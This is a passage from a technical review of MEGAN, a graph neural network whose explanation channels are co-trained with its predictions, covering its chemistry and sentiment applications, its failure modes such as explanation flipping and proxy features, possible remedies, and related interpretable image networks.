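| Energy gap, 2022 | about 500,000 molecules | 3 | R² = 0.90 | 0.67 |

The Fidelity* values of different tasks are not comparable.

### Film reviews

Half of the film reviews are positive and half negative. To turn a review into a graph, Teufel and colleagues joined each word to the two words on either side. They initially represented each word with 50 numbers from GloVe, a table of word representations from 2014. Their classifier was about as accurate as an earlier graph network with GloVe, which had an F1 of 0.85, but clearly worse than a model built on the language model BERT. The 2022 version of *MEGAN* gives the BERT-based model's F1 as 0.97, and the 2023 version gives it as 0.92.

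The Fidelity* of 1.00 is probably the highest possible score. The probabilities of the two classes add up to 1, so removing the channels one at a time can lower them by at most 1 in total, or an average of 0.5 per channel. To get 1.00, Teufel and colleagues probably counted the change in both probabilities each time. Both quartiles were also 1.00, so the directions were right in almost every run. The masks covered only about one word in a hundred.

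In the selected reviews, the channels mostly marked words that express an opinion. For a review of *Avengers: Endgame*, the negative channel marked "bad" and the positive channel marked "breathtaking" and "best". An enthusiastic review of a Frank Zappa concert film contained hardly any negative adjectives, and the negative channel stayed empty.

Other choices were wrong. The positive channel marked "director", which expresses no opinion. The network also failed to recognize sarcasm and negation. In one review, the positive channel marked the mock praise at the start, and the negative channel marked a later remark that explicit material is "never a bad thing" when there is a reason for it. A likely reason for the second error is that "bad" is so much more common in negative reviews that counting it as negative works well, even if it is sometimes wrong. The message passing had enough range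 to take "never" into account. The network had five layers and each word was joined to words up to two places away, so the embedding of "bad" could include information from ten words in either direction.

### Solubility in water

The 2022 solubility networks were trained on about 7,000 molecules from AqSolDB and tested on a separate set of 1,290 compounds that other researchers had already used for testing. Their root-mean-square error was 0.59 log S units, compared with 0.54 on the same compounds for an earlier model that combined several predictors.

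In the examples Teufel and colleagues show, the negative channel marks carbon chains and rings, and the positive channel marks groups with oxygen or nitrogen, which matches textbook chemistry. For molecules made only of carbon and hydrogen, the positive channel was usually empty, as expected. But these molecules received similar masks even though their solubilities differed considerably. Teufel and colleagues concede that two masks are not enough to explain such differences.

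The paper also shows four failures. One came from the 30th run, which also supplied the good examples. For a molecule with many oxygen and nitrogen groups, the negative channel was strongly active and the positive one only weakly. The network's prediction for this molecule was also far off, which might have served as a warning. The other three failures came from the 10th run, where the explanations were worse overall. Both channels marked much the same atoms, yet the predictions were fairly accurate, so a user who checked only the network's accuracy would have had no reason to distrust its masks.

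The Fidelity* of 7.15 is also too large to be reassuring. A change of 7 units in log S is a ten-million-fold change in concentration, while the reported error and R² imply that the measured values in the test set have a standard deviation of only about 2. As with the coloured graphs, removing a channel changed the prediction in the right direction on average, but by an implausible amount.

In 2023, Teufel and colleagues trained a network with three layers instead of five and increased γ from 0.5 to 1.0. Mean Fidelity* was now 2.50, and it varied greatly across the five runs (standard deviation 2.29). They also compared their masks with GNNExplainer masks for a network that predicted equally well, and found no recognizable chemical pattern in the GNNExplainer masks.

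The 2023 paper also compares ten graph networks on two other molecular datasets, and MEGAN came second on both. MEGAN was trained without the explanation loss for this comparison, so its ranking reflects the architecture and doesn't show whether co-training reduces accuracy.

### Energy gaps of light-emitting molecules

Chemists have reliable rules of thumb for solubility, but few for the singlet–triplet energy gap, the difference in energy between two excited states of a molecule. Molecules with a small gap are candidates for cheaper light-emitting materials. The dataset contains about half a million molecules whose gaps come from quantum-chemical simulations. Because of its size, Teufel and colleagues could do only three training runs.

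They sort the motifs in their examples by how much chemists already knew about them:

- **Known effects:** The negative channel marked triarylamine bridges, in which a nitrogen atom connects three aromatic rings. These bridges twist the parts of a molecule that donate and accept electrons out of alignment, and the twist reduces the gap.
- **Earlier hypotheses:** The negative channel marked carbonyl groups, while the positive channel marked conjugated bridges as well as thiophene and thiazole rings. Friederich, one of the developers of MEGAN, had proposed these effects with other colleagues in 2021, using decision trees.
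- **New hypotheses:** The positive channel marked silane groups, phosphine oxides, benzotriazole derivatives and triazole bridges, and the negative channel marked cyano groups.

Silane groups and phosphine oxides appeared in the positive channel in all three runs, so the result did not depend on one set of starting weights. However, repeated runs on the same data can reproduce an accidental correlation. A stronger test would be to add or remove one of these groups in a series of molecules and simulate the gap again, which Teufel and colleagues did not do. The new motifs are therefore suggestions for chemists to investigate.

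### Collecting the masks into concepts

Someone who wants to know which motifs a network uses in general would have to look through a large number of masks. In 2024, Teufel and Friederich automated this search with MEGAN2, the version of the network with a separate projection for each channel and a contrastive loss. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For every graph, MEGAN2 computes one list of numbers per channel, which mainly represents the motif that the channel marks. The algorithm HDBSCAN finds dense groups of similar lists within each channel. Each group is a concept, and graphs that fit no group remain unassigned.
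2. The average change in the prediction when the channel is removed from the graphs in a group serves as an estimate of the concept's effect.
3. A genetic algorithm repeatedly deletes random nodes and edges from the graphs in the group. It searches for the smallest graph that still resembles the group, which serves as the concept's prototype.

The first test used BA2Motifs, a standard set of 1,000 random graphs whose class depends on whether they contain a house-shaped motif or a ring of five nodes. The network classified every test graph correctly, and the masks reached a node AUC of 0.96. The procedure returned 14 concepts where two would have been enough. Each showed either the house or the ring, and concepts with the same motif differed only in how it was attached to the rest of the graph.

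MEGAN2 and the original network both reached a node AUC of 0.99 and an edge AUC of 0.95 on a version of RbMotifs with 10,000 graphs. Over five runs, the procedure found an average of 18.6 concepts with MEGAN2 and 7.8 with the original network. Many of the additional concepts were duplicates or combinations, since the dataset has only four motifs, but Teufel and Friederich count the higher number as an improvement. The concepts covered all four motifs, and none were irrelevant.

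The mutagenicity dataset is a harder test. It contains about 6,500 molecules with results from the Ames test, which measures whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria. Earlier methods of this kind had mostly identified the nitro group, and one generated molecules that cannot exist. Teufel and Friederich compared their concepts with a list of 39 harmful motifs that chemists published in 2005. In the mutagenic channel they found nitro groups, fused aromatic rings, aromatic amines, azides and epoxides, all of which chemists associate with mutations.

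The other channel contained trifluoromethyl and sulfonic acid groups, which are possibly detoxifying according to the paper that published the 2005 list. A single mask for harmful groups would have missed these. But Teufel and Friederich picked out the matches they compared and gave no count of how many of the 39 motifs the concepts covered. At least one concept was also inconsistent, since haloalkenes appeared in both channels.

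Teufel and Friederich also asked the language model GPT-4 to suggest why each prototype has its effect. Some answers repeated known chemistry, but others started from a mistake. In one case, GPT-4 mistook an aromatic amine, where the nitrogen is attached to the ring, for a pyridine, where it is part of the ring, and so explained the wrong group.

### A laboratory test with drug-like molecules

Sturm and colleagues used data on 12,338 molecules that clump and 177,048 that do not to predict clumping in drug screening. On a test set with equal numbers of both, MEGAN classified 82 per cent correctly, compared with 73 per cent for their reimplementation of an earlier model. It did less well on 58 drugs from other studies, correctly classifying 24 of the 28 that do not clump but only 15 of the 30 that do.

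The masks can be hard to interpret. Two molecules in the training data differ by a single methyl group, and only the one with this group clumps. MEGAN classified both correctly but did not mark the methyl group as important. Instead, its masks for the two molecules highlighted different parts of their shared ring system. The methyl group had evidently changed the embeddings of the ring atoms, so the masks show where the network's evidence was located, but not which change caused the difference.

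Sturm and colleagues also extracted 134 concepts from the channel for clumping and 25 from the other channel. In a pattern that was new to them, the network often treated urea groups as evidence for clumping and thiourea groups, which have a sulfur atom in place of the oxygen, as evidence against it. Neither group was noticeably more common in one class than in the other, which is surprising because the method depends on correlations between motifs and classes. The network may be evaluating these groups together with their surroundings. For example, thiourea groups next to a carbonyl group appeared in the channel for clumping, and a count of all thiourea groups would hide such differences.

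To find non-clumping alternatives to a molecule that clumps, Sturm and colleagues generated between 100 and 1,000 slightly altered versions of it and selected those whose predicted class changed most. For the drug clioquinol, one suggestion was to add a methyl group to the oxygen atom, which stops the oxygen from donating a hydrogen bond. They made this compound and measured particle size in solution at concentrations from 0.5 to 100 micromolar. Clioquinol formed clumps at higher concentrations and the altered compound did not, as MEGAN had predicted.

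This experiment confirms one prediction on one new compound. It is weaker evidence about the channels, because the selection used only the predicted class. The masks did fit the result, since the channel for clumping had marked the area around clioquinol's nitrogen and oxygen atoms.

The chemists in this study work at the University of Manitoba in Canada, but two of MEGAN's developers co-wrote it. MEGAN's developers were also involved, to varying degrees, in the other experiments from 2022 to 2026. Independent replications of explanation co-training are hard to find, and an outside group repeating the comparison across values of γ on real data would add more than another application.

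### Using the explanations to generate graphs

In November 2026, *Generating Graphs for a Reason* put the concepts to a new use, generating graphs. Existing generators can produce a molecule with a desired property, but they don't let the user choose the motif responsible for it. In the study, the user can specify both, for example by requesting a coloured graph with the value 1 that contains a particular red motif.

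The generator, DeFoG, starts from a random graph and changes its nodes and edges step by step until the result resembles the training data. Three additions guide it towards a request:

- The property adapter is a small network that receives the requested value and adjusts the calculations inside the generator, whose own weights stay fixed.
- The concept adapter works in the same way but receives the requested concept.
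- Feynman–Kac steering develops 16 graphs in parallel. At intermediate steps, MEGAN scores how well each of them fits the request, and the procedure copies promising graphs and discards poor ones.

The coloured graphs came from a larger version of RbMotifs with almost 100,000 graphs. The study tested 30 combinations of six concepts and five values, and generated 1,024 graphs for most of the comparisons in each combination. A graph met the request if its exact value was within 1 of the target and MEGAN detected the requested concept in it. A second experiment used drug-like molecules and log P, a measure of how a substance divides between an oily liquid and water. Software can calculate log P from a molecule's structure. The table shows the average share of graphs that met both parts of the request.

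| Method | Coloured graphs | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 4% | 0.3% |
| With property adapter | 11% | 1.5% |
| With concept adapter | 22% | 7% |
| With both adapters | 28% | 19% |
| With steering only | 41% | 6% |
| With both adapters and steering | 54% | 68% |

The rise from 4 to 54 per cent is the combined effect of the concepts, the adapters and the steering. It shows that the concepts from a co-trained network are specific enough to guide a generator, but not how much co-training contributed, because the study did not test concepts from a network trained without it. Results also depended on the training data, and almost no generated graph met the request for three combinations of coloured motifs and values that were absent from that data. Steering made the generated molecules less varied, and only 36 per cent of those from the best method were distinct.

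The scores are also partly circular, because the same MEGAN network defines the concepts, guides the steering and determines whether a graph contains the requested concept. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* acknowledges this and adds an independent check for four concepts that each correspond to a single chemical group, such as a benzene ring with a chlorine atom. With both adapters and steering, 88 per cent of the molecules contained the group, and MEGAN detected the concept in 82 per cent. Without steering, 72 per cent contained the group, but MEGAN detected the concept in only 34 per cent. The generated molecules therefore usually contained the right group, but MEGAN's concepts depend on more than the group.

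One result on the coloured graphs bears more directly on the assigned meanings. When graphs were generated for a concept with no value requested, their values differed from those of real graphs with the same concept. For 18 of the 19 concepts, the generated graphs had lower values if the concept belonged to the negative channel and higher values if it belonged to the positive one. These values were computed from the motifs in each graph, without using MEGAN's predictions, so the concepts in each channel were associated with motifs of the right polarity.

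*Generating Graphs for a Reason* also tests the direction of each channel separately, which earlier work had not done. It reports the share of test graphs for which a channel moves the prediction in the direction of its assigned meaning. For the coloured graphs, the shares were 73 and 74 per cent. Even a very good network might not reach 100 per cent, because when a graph has no blue motifs, the negative channel has nothing to mark, and its small remaining effect can go in either direction.

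The mutagenicity network did worse. It classified 76 per cent of unseen molecules correctly, slightly fewer than a random forest (a much simpler model), although that was tested on different splits of the data. More importantly, the network's channel for harmless molecules moved the prediction in the right direction for only 34 per cent of the test molecules. The study's explanation is that harmless molecules have no structural feature of their own. A molecule is often harmless because it lacks a dangerous group, and a mask can only mark atoms that are present. The explanation loss still pushes this channel towards a high sum on every harmless molecule, so the channel has to mark some atoms anyway.

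The detoxifying groups that Teufel and Friederich reported in 2024 came from a different trained network, so this failure does not refute their finding. But it does mean that a chemist can't accept this channel's label without checking it, even when some of the channel's groups look familiar.

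## How a channel comes to mean something else

The channel for harmless molecules in the mutagenicity network shows that co-training can leave a channel without its assigned meaning. Sometimes training stops at a network with a higher loss than necessary, and restarting training may help. In other cases the mask with the wrong meaning has the lowest loss, so even perfect training would produce it.

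We can calculate which is the case in the setting with three graphs per channel. Each blue motif lowers a graph's value by 1 and each red one raises it by 1. The negative channel trains on graph 1 (one blue motif), graph 2 (two blue and one red) and graph 3 (two blue), with targets of 1, 1 and 2. If it marks only blue motifs, its total squared error is at least 5/9. The positive channel trains on graphs 4, 5 and 6, which are the same graphs with the colours swapped.

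### Explanation flipping

Explanation flipping is a failure in which channels learn each other's assigned meanings. Teufel and colleagues observed it on rare occasions, even with reasonable values of γ, and attribute it to "a particularly disadvantageous initialization" of the network.

A flipped network does not have the lowest explanation loss. If the negative channel gives each red motif an importance of 1 and ignores the blue ones, its sums on the three graphs are 0, 1 and 0. The squared errors then add up to 5, nine times the total for the best mask of blue motifs.

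Training can still get stuck there, because the prediction loss resists the correction. Suppose F has learned to subtract whatever the positive channel marks and to add whatever the negative channel marks. In graph 1, the positive channel gives the blue motif an importance of 1, so the prediction is −1, which is correct. The explanation loss now raises the motif's importance w in the negative channel, but this also raises the prediction to −1 + w. If F and the positive channel stay fixed, the two losses for this graph add up to

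(γ/2) · (w − 1)² + w²

which is smallest at w = γ/(2 + γ). With γ = 1 the importance stops at 1/3, and with γ = 0.1 at about 0.05. To get further, training has to change how F uses the channels.

A flip makes Fidelity* negative, but it can't be detected from either the prediction loss or the sparsity loss. An unusually high explanation loss at the end of training is another warning sign.

The simplest remedy is to train several networks from different starting weights and keep one in which both channels pass the direction test. If one start in twenty flipped the channels, three independent starts would all fail only once in 8,000 attempts. Teufel and colleagues trained up to 50 networks per setting, but mainly to measure how much the results varied. A larger γ early in training might also help, since with γ = 10 the importance in the example would reach 0.83 before F had to change. The published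 settings list only one γ per run.

### Explanation leakage

Explanation leakage occurs when evidence that belongs to one channel also appears, often faintly, in another. (Concept leakage is a different problem, in which a concept output carries information about the task beyond its true label.) Teufel and colleagues saw explanation leakage about as rarely as flipping. The calculation above suggests that it can arise when a network has only partly corrected a flip, because blue motifs then appear in both channels.

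The choice of training examples is another cause. In regression, the explanation loss can remove red motifs from the negative channel only on graphs that contain red motifs and still have a value below the reference. Of the three graphs, only graph 2 does. If the negative channel gives red an importance of 0.1, the total squared error rises from 0.56 to 0.68, but without graph 2 this leak would not increase the error at all. Motifs that strongly raise the value are therefore more likely to leak, because few graphs that contain them fall below the reference.

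The sparsity loss works against leakage, but the prediction loss may preserve it once F has learned to use the leaked evidence. Leakage hardly changes the average Fidelity*, but it is easier to see on graphs that contain only one kind of evidence. Suppose a red motif raises the prediction by 0.9 through the positive channel and by 0.1 through the negative one. On graph 4, which has one red motif and no blue ones, removing the negative channel lowers the prediction by 0.1, although removing that channel should never lower it. On graphs with blue motifs, the blue motifs' larger effect hides this error.

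### Double attribution

In Teufel and Friederich's mutagenicity model, haloalkenes appear as a motif in both channels, perhaps because the evidence does not add up linearly. They call the haloalkene concept in the non-mutagenic channel "high-fidelity", so the usual test did not expose this double attribution.

A model can pass the test with a motif that has no net effect. For example, F might add 2 to its mutagenicity score when a haloalkene appears in the mutagenic channel and subtract 2 when it appears in the other. Removing either channel then moves the score in the expected direction, but removing the haloalkene from both changes nothing. Because the two contributions cancel, they don't change the prediction loss. The sparsity loss penalises both, but may be too weak to eliminate them.

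Attributing the same motif to both classes can also be correct, if the motif acts differently in different surroundings. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* gives an example with aromatic amines. In a generated molecule that the model classified as mutagenic, the amine sits across the ring from an acetamido group, which can stabilize the reactive ion that causes mutations. In one classified as non-mutagenic, the amine sits next to a chlorine atom, a pattern that chemists generally associate with lower mutagenic activity. The paper calls this explanation a conjecture, because only the model had classified the two molecules.

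Researchers could separate the two explanations by using the suppression mask to remove the motif from both channels at once in many molecules. If the contributions merely cancel, the predictions barely change, but if the surroundings matter, the predictions rise for some molecules and fall for others.

### Proxy features

The remaining failures are hypothetical examples calculated on invented graphs. In each, the mask with the wrong meaning fits the targets at least as well as the blue motifs do.

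A proxy feature has no effect on the value but varies with it in the data. Suppose the three graphs also contain neutral grey nodes, one in graph 1, one in graph 2 and two in graph 3. If the negative channel gives each grey node an importance of 1 and ignores all motifs, its sums are 1, 1 and 2. These sums match every target exactly, whereas the blue motifs leave an error of 5/9. The blue motifs do worse because graph 2 contains a red motif that cancels one of them, and the channel cannot subtract. With the grey nodes, the channel doesn't need to subtract, because their number already follows the net value.

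The prediction loss does not correct this error on the three graphs, because F can predict their values exactly by counting grey nodes. Whether the sparsity loss helps depends on how many grey nodes occur on the other side of the reference value. The network gets the maximum score on Fidelity*, because removing the negative channel raises the three predictions by 1, 1 and 2. Only a comparison with the true motifs would reveal the error.

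Networks may learn a proxy even where the true cause would fit equally well. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) refers to their simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple patterns first, even spurious ones. A network may then give very confident explanations that credit the wrong feature. One of the paper's strategies is therefore to look for the graphs with the most concentrated explanations. It converts the gradient scores of a graph's nodes into shares that add up to 1, calculates their entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread), and divides by the logarithm of the graph's size. Four equal shares give the maximum of 1, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12. By this reasoning, a sharp mask in MEGAN is not evidence that the channel has found the right motif.

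### Features that occur in every graph

A node that occurs exactly once in every graph can act like a constant in the mask. In the earlier example, the best fit for the negative channel was 1/2 for blue motifs and 1/2 for a grey node. The explanation loss does not train the channel to drop the node, because it sets no target on graphs from the other side.

The prediction loss may not remove the node. If both channels use this solution, the node's two contributions cancel, so F can predict every value exactly as 2 · (S_pos − S_neg).

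Including the constant node in the mask even raises Fidelity*, by exactly 1 on each of the six graphs. Graph 4, for example, has no blue motif, so removing the negative channel should change nothing. With the constant node in the mask, removing that channel raises the prediction from 1 to 2, which is scored as a move in the right direction. Fidelity* for this graph is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for masks that mark only the motifs. Constant features may therefore be one reason why the Fidelity* of the coloured-graph networks exceeded what the motifs can contribute.

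The sparsity loss is the main protection here, but an unsuitable reference value weakens it. If the reference value moves from 0 to −0.5, every target of the positive channel grows by 0.5, and a constant node can supply exactly that amount. The node's best importance in the positive channel doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the β needed to remove it doubles from about 4 to about 8 per cent of γ.

Designers could also add a trainable constant to each channel sum, which would do the same job without marking any node. kgcnn's regression code has no such constant. A simple check is to run the model on graphs without relevant evidence, where both channels should be nearly empty. The solubility model partly passed such a check, since its positive channel usually stayed empty on molecules made only of carbon and hydrogen.

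### Tasks in which the evidence does not add up

Both channels can mark the same motifs if a graph's value depends on whether it contains exactly one of two motifs, as in the earlier example with distant motifs. Suppose graphs with exactly one of the motifs have the value +1 and all others −1. Each motif might then have an importance of 1 in the positive channel and 1/2 in the negative one.

A network can predict perfectly from these masks. The pooled lists can include the channel sums, for instance if one number in every node embedding is always 1. F could then calculate

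ŷ = −1 + 2 · S_pos − 8 · max(0, S_neg − 0.5)

The table shows what happens when researchers remove a channel.

| Motifs in the graph | S_pos | S_neg | Prediction | Without positive channel | Without negative channel | Fidelity* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | −1 | −5 | +3 | 4 |

Every change is in the expected direction, so Fidelity* does not detect the problem. The prediction loss is already zero, and the sparsity loss shrinks the masks but cannot remove the motifs that F needs. If every graph also contained a constant node, the negative channel could fit its targets exactly by marking only that node, which would be even less informative.

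Removing one motif from both channels at once reveals the interaction. This lowers the prediction from +1 to −1 in a graph with only that motif, but raises it from −1 to +1 in a graph with both motifs. Because the motif's effect changes sign depending on whether the other motif is present, the motif doesn't belong to either channel alone.

Some tasks may need a different form of explanation. Azzolin and colleagues tested classifiers that combine a self-explaining graph network with a linear rule based on the summed features of all nodes. In one task, a graph belonged to the positive class if it contained a cycle and at least two red nodes. The version built on the graph network GSAT reached 100 per cent accuracy with both parts, but only 50 per cent without the graph network and 60 per cent without the rule. When the task was only to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, the rule alone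 reached 100 per cent. This design leaves counting to the linear rule instead of the mask, but it has no channels with an assigned direction.

### Information carried by neighbours

Because message passing comes before the masks, MEGAN could mark only an irrelevant green node that carries information about the motifs nearby. The explanation loss can even favour such a mask. Suppose the importances are scaled down by half, so the targets for the three graphs are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Each graph also contains one green node, close enough to all the motifs to receive their information. The network can store the number of blue motifs minus the number of red ones in the green node's embedding, then set the node's importance in the negative channel to half this difference, or to nearly zero if the difference is negative.

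The green node alone now fits all three targets almost exactly. It has an advantage over the blue motifs because the network can subtract red motifs from blue ones inside an embedding, which a channel cannot do in its sum.

The other checks do not help either. The prediction loss is low because F can read the value from the green node's importance in the two channels. The green node also adds slightly less to the sparsity loss than the best mask of blue motifs, since its total importance over all six graphs is 2 and the mask's is 2.33. Fidelity* is positive wherever the negative channel has an effect. A higher multiplier would make the targets too large for one node, but several irrelevant nodes could still reach them together.

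In the study of clumping by Sturm and colleagues, the masks for the two molecules that differed by one methyl group suggest that trained networks do store evidence in neighbouring atoms. MEGAN2's contrastive loss is unlikely to prevent this. For each graph, Teufel and Friederich compute a second version of a channel's embedding that leaves out all nodes outside the mask, but they remove those nodes only during pooling, when the marked nodes already contain information from their neighbours.

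One possible check is to have the network explain its own explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes how a self-explaining network produces an edge mask, then processes the masked graph to produce a second one. The average difference between the two masks measures the network's inconsistency. On datasets with human-annotated explanations, the masks differed mainly on unimportant edges.

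This check could expose the green node in MEGAN. After the first mask removes the motifs, the node's embedding no longer contains their difference, so its importance should change. The check would not expose a grey proxy, because a network that marks every grey node would mark the same ones again.

### Which remedies address which failures

Training from several different sets of starting weights helps against flipping, because flipping depends on those weights. It does little against proxies or constant nodes, since every run uses the same data and the wrong mask has the lower loss. Fixing those failures requires changing the loss or the data.

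One option is a silence term, which penalizes the importance a channel gives to graphs on the other side of the reference value. For the negative channel, it could add (γ/2) · S_neg² for every graph above the reference. The next table shows the best importances in the negative channel, first for blue motifs and then for grey nodes, with γ = 1 and the prediction loss left out.

| Grey nodes in graphs 1–3 | Grey nodes in graphs 4–6 | Explanation loss alone | With sparsity loss, β = 0.1 | With silence term | With added copies without grey nodes |
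|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 and 0 | 0.70 and 0 | 0.76 and 0.07 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.64 and 0.07 | 0.71 and 0.17 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.93 | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.17 |

The silence term works well if grey nodes are equally common on both sides. It is useless in the last row, where grey nodes occur only in graphs with low values. It would also fail to remove the green node, whose importance in the negative channel is already close to zero on graphs 4 to 6.

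The drawback of the silence term is that it can suppress the opposing evidence that the two channels are meant to show. Graph 5 has a value above the reference but contains a blue motif, and the term penalizes the negative channel for marking that motif. With five times the weight on the term, the best importance of blue motifs falls to 0.5. In the running example, menthol is slightly more soluble than average, so the term would push its carbon ring out of the negative channel.

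Teufel and colleagues' classification formula already includes a form of silence term, because every graph trains every channel. If the 2024 mutagenicity model used this formula, the haloalkenes show that the term does not reliably prevent double attribution. The regression formula has no such term, and neither does kgcnn's regression code. The documented settings of Teufel and colleagues' newer PyTorch package do not include one either.

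The intervention in the last column of the table adds copies of graphs 1 to 3 to the data, with the grey nodes removed and the values unchanged, since grey nodes have no effect on them. This removes much of the correlation between the grey nodes and the value, and it is the only remedy in the table that works in the last row. A short program can make the copies for synthetic graphs, but removing a group from a molecule may change the property, so chemists would have to measure or simulate each new compound.

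A generator could propose molecules that contain a suspected motif but have an unusual value for it. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* shows how difficult this is even for coloured graphs. With both adapters and steering, 93 per cent of the generated graphs met the request when the training data often combined the concept with the requested value, but only 41 per cent did for rarer combinations. The study used its graphs to evaluate the generator and did not retrain MEGAN on them, so it does not show whether such data would correct a channel.

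## Other ways to assign features to channels by subsets of the data

In regression, the explanation loss ignores a channel on graphs from the other side of the reference value, so unwanted features can stay in that channel's mask. Several methods for images and text also use chosen examples to determine what a part of a network represents. They differ in what those examples change and in what the part learns from the other examples.

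### Image filters that respond to one category

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, small grids of weights that it slides across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. In an ordinary network, one filter in a late layer may respond to both the heads and the legs of cats. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, add a loss that pushes each late-layer filter to respond to one part of one category of object.

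The loss compares a filter's feature map x, with n × n entries, to n² + 1 templates. There is one positive template for each position where the part could be, with the entries

t_ij = τ · max(1 − β · d_ij/n, −1)

where d_ij is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from that position, and τ and β are constants. The negative template, for images of other categories, is −τ everywhere. The loss is the negative mutual information between feature maps and templates:

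L_filter = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) · log(p(x|T)/p(x))

p(x|T) = exp(Σ_ij x_ij t_ij)/Z_T

Here p(T) is a fixed prior and Z_T makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is low if every feature map clearly fits one template.

On a 4 × 4 map with β = 4, the value in the paper, the positive template is τ at the part's position, 0 one step away and −τ everywhere else. A map with a single activation of 3 at that position has a fit of 3τ. A second activation of 3 three steps away reduces the fit to 0, so the loss discourages filters that respond in several places. On an image from another category, the fit to the negative template is −τ times the sum of all activations, so the fit is highest when the map is empty. That sum is the image version of a channel sum, so the filter loss includes a silence term.

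The algorithm gives each filter the category whose images activate it most on average, and the filter comes to represent a part through training. The designers don't choose what a filter will mean, whereas in co-training they do, so researchers have to look at a filter to find out which part it represents. Two filters can't swap labels, because the labels come from the trained filters.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a filter's strongest responses overlapped with the annotated body part it matched best. For the VGG-16 network, the average across six kinds of animal rose from 0.495 to 0.770. Accuracy fell from 98.7 to 95.4 per cent at telling one animal from everything else, but rose from 89.7 to 91.6 per cent at telling the six animals apart.

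The method didn't always help. In VGG-S, a smaller network, the score for sheep fell from 0.287 to 0.251. A filter can also keep responding to the wrong category, because the negative template is used only in the loss. During prediction, the network applies a positive template to every image and passes on whatever activation remains near the peak.

*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018) reused the filter loss to prepare networks for explanation by decision trees. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) added the option of manually assigning a named part to a filter. Manual assignment brings the method closer to co-training, but it requires images with human-annotated parts.

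Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, tie filters to classes with gates instead of templates. A matrix G contains a number between 0 and 1 for every class and filter. During training, the network classifies images in two ways, once normally and once after multiplying each filter's output by its gate for the correct class. The total loss is

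L = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ · CE(y, ŷ_G) + λ₂ · d(‖G‖₁, g)

CE is the cross-entropy, ŷ is the normal prediction and ŷ_G is the gated one. The last term penalizes the sum of all gates if it exceeds a limit g, so most gates have to close. Each filter keeps at least one gate fully open. In practice, training alternates between the two kinds of prediction because the gradient through the mostly closed gates is weak. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, one epoch in three used the gates.

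For an image of a plane, the gated prediction multiplies the outputs of the filters for other classes by zero, so it provides no gradient for these filters and does not directly train them to stay inactive. Liang and colleagues argue that they still become less active, because the network has to classify the plane correctly both with and without them.

On CIFAR-10, a standard network classified 91.7 per cent of images correctly and a gated one 91.9 per cent. Gating raised the average mutual information between a filter and its most closely related class from 0.112 to 0.160. After Liang and colleagues removed the gated network's filters for planes, it could no longer recognize planes. The standard network still could after they removed the 10 per cent of its filters that responded most to planes. On the much larger dataset ImageNet, gating reduced accuracy from 69.8 to 67.8 per cent.

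The gates need the correct label, so the network can't use them on new images. At test time every filter is open, and a filter for planes can contribute to the prediction "ship". Classes may share filters, and Liang and colleagues link this to errors between similar classes, such as cars and trucks or ships and planes. In one variant they fixed the gates before training, with six filters for each of the ten classes and four shared by all classes. This variant is the closest to co-training for classification, since the designers decide in advance which class each filter is assigned to.

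### Example images that choose a direction

Concept whitening takes its examples from a separate dataset, so a concept does not have to be one of the classes that the network predicts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a normalization step inside an image network with two operations. The first, whitening, shifts and rescales the layer's outputs so that every axis has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two axes correlate:

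ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here z is the layer's output for one image, μ is the mean output and Σ is the covariance matrix. Whitening does not determine where the axes point, because if Q is any rotation or reflection, QᵀW meets the same condition as W. MEGAN's channels can swap places in a similar way, but whitening allows infinitely many directions for the axes.

The second operation uses the example images to choose Q. If concept j has n_j example images and q_j is the j-th column of Q, the method maximizes

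Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_z q_j · ψ(z), subject to QᵀQ = I

where the inner sum runs over the outputs for the examples of concept j. Each concept's images should therefore score as high as possible on their own axis, while all axes stay at right angles.

Suppose a whitened layer has two axes, and images of airplanes average (0.6, 0.8) while images of beds average (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at right angles, so Q can align one axis with each. Airplanes then average 1 on their own axis and 0 on the other. If the second concept is instead sky, whose images average (0.8, 0.6), the two directions are close together, and the best Q gives each concept 0.8 on its own axis and 0.6 on the other's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that usually appear together, such as airplanes and sky.

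Training on the concept images changes only Q, once every 20 batches, while all other weights stay fixed. It selects directions in what the network has already learned, whereas training on the graphs in co-training updates all the weights that produce a mask. The objective also doesn't penalize high activations along an axis on other images, but they can't be high on all of them because whitening keeps the axis's mean activation at 0.

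Chen and colleagues tested concept whitening on photographs of places. After one additional epoch of training, top-1 accuracy changed from 54.5 to 53.9 per cent for one network and from 55.3 to 55.5 per cent for another. They also measured how similar the internal representations of images were across seven concepts. The similarity between images of different concepts, relative to that between images of the same concept, averaged 0.94 in a standard network, 0.85 in a network with an auxiliary loss that trained each of several axes to recognize one concept, and 0.35 with concept whitening.

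This last result is relevant to co-training because an auxiliary loss, which co-training also relies on, can teach an output to detect its concept without separating the concepts inside the network. The comparison is biased towards whitening, though, because whitening removes correlations by design and the similarity score largely measures correlations.

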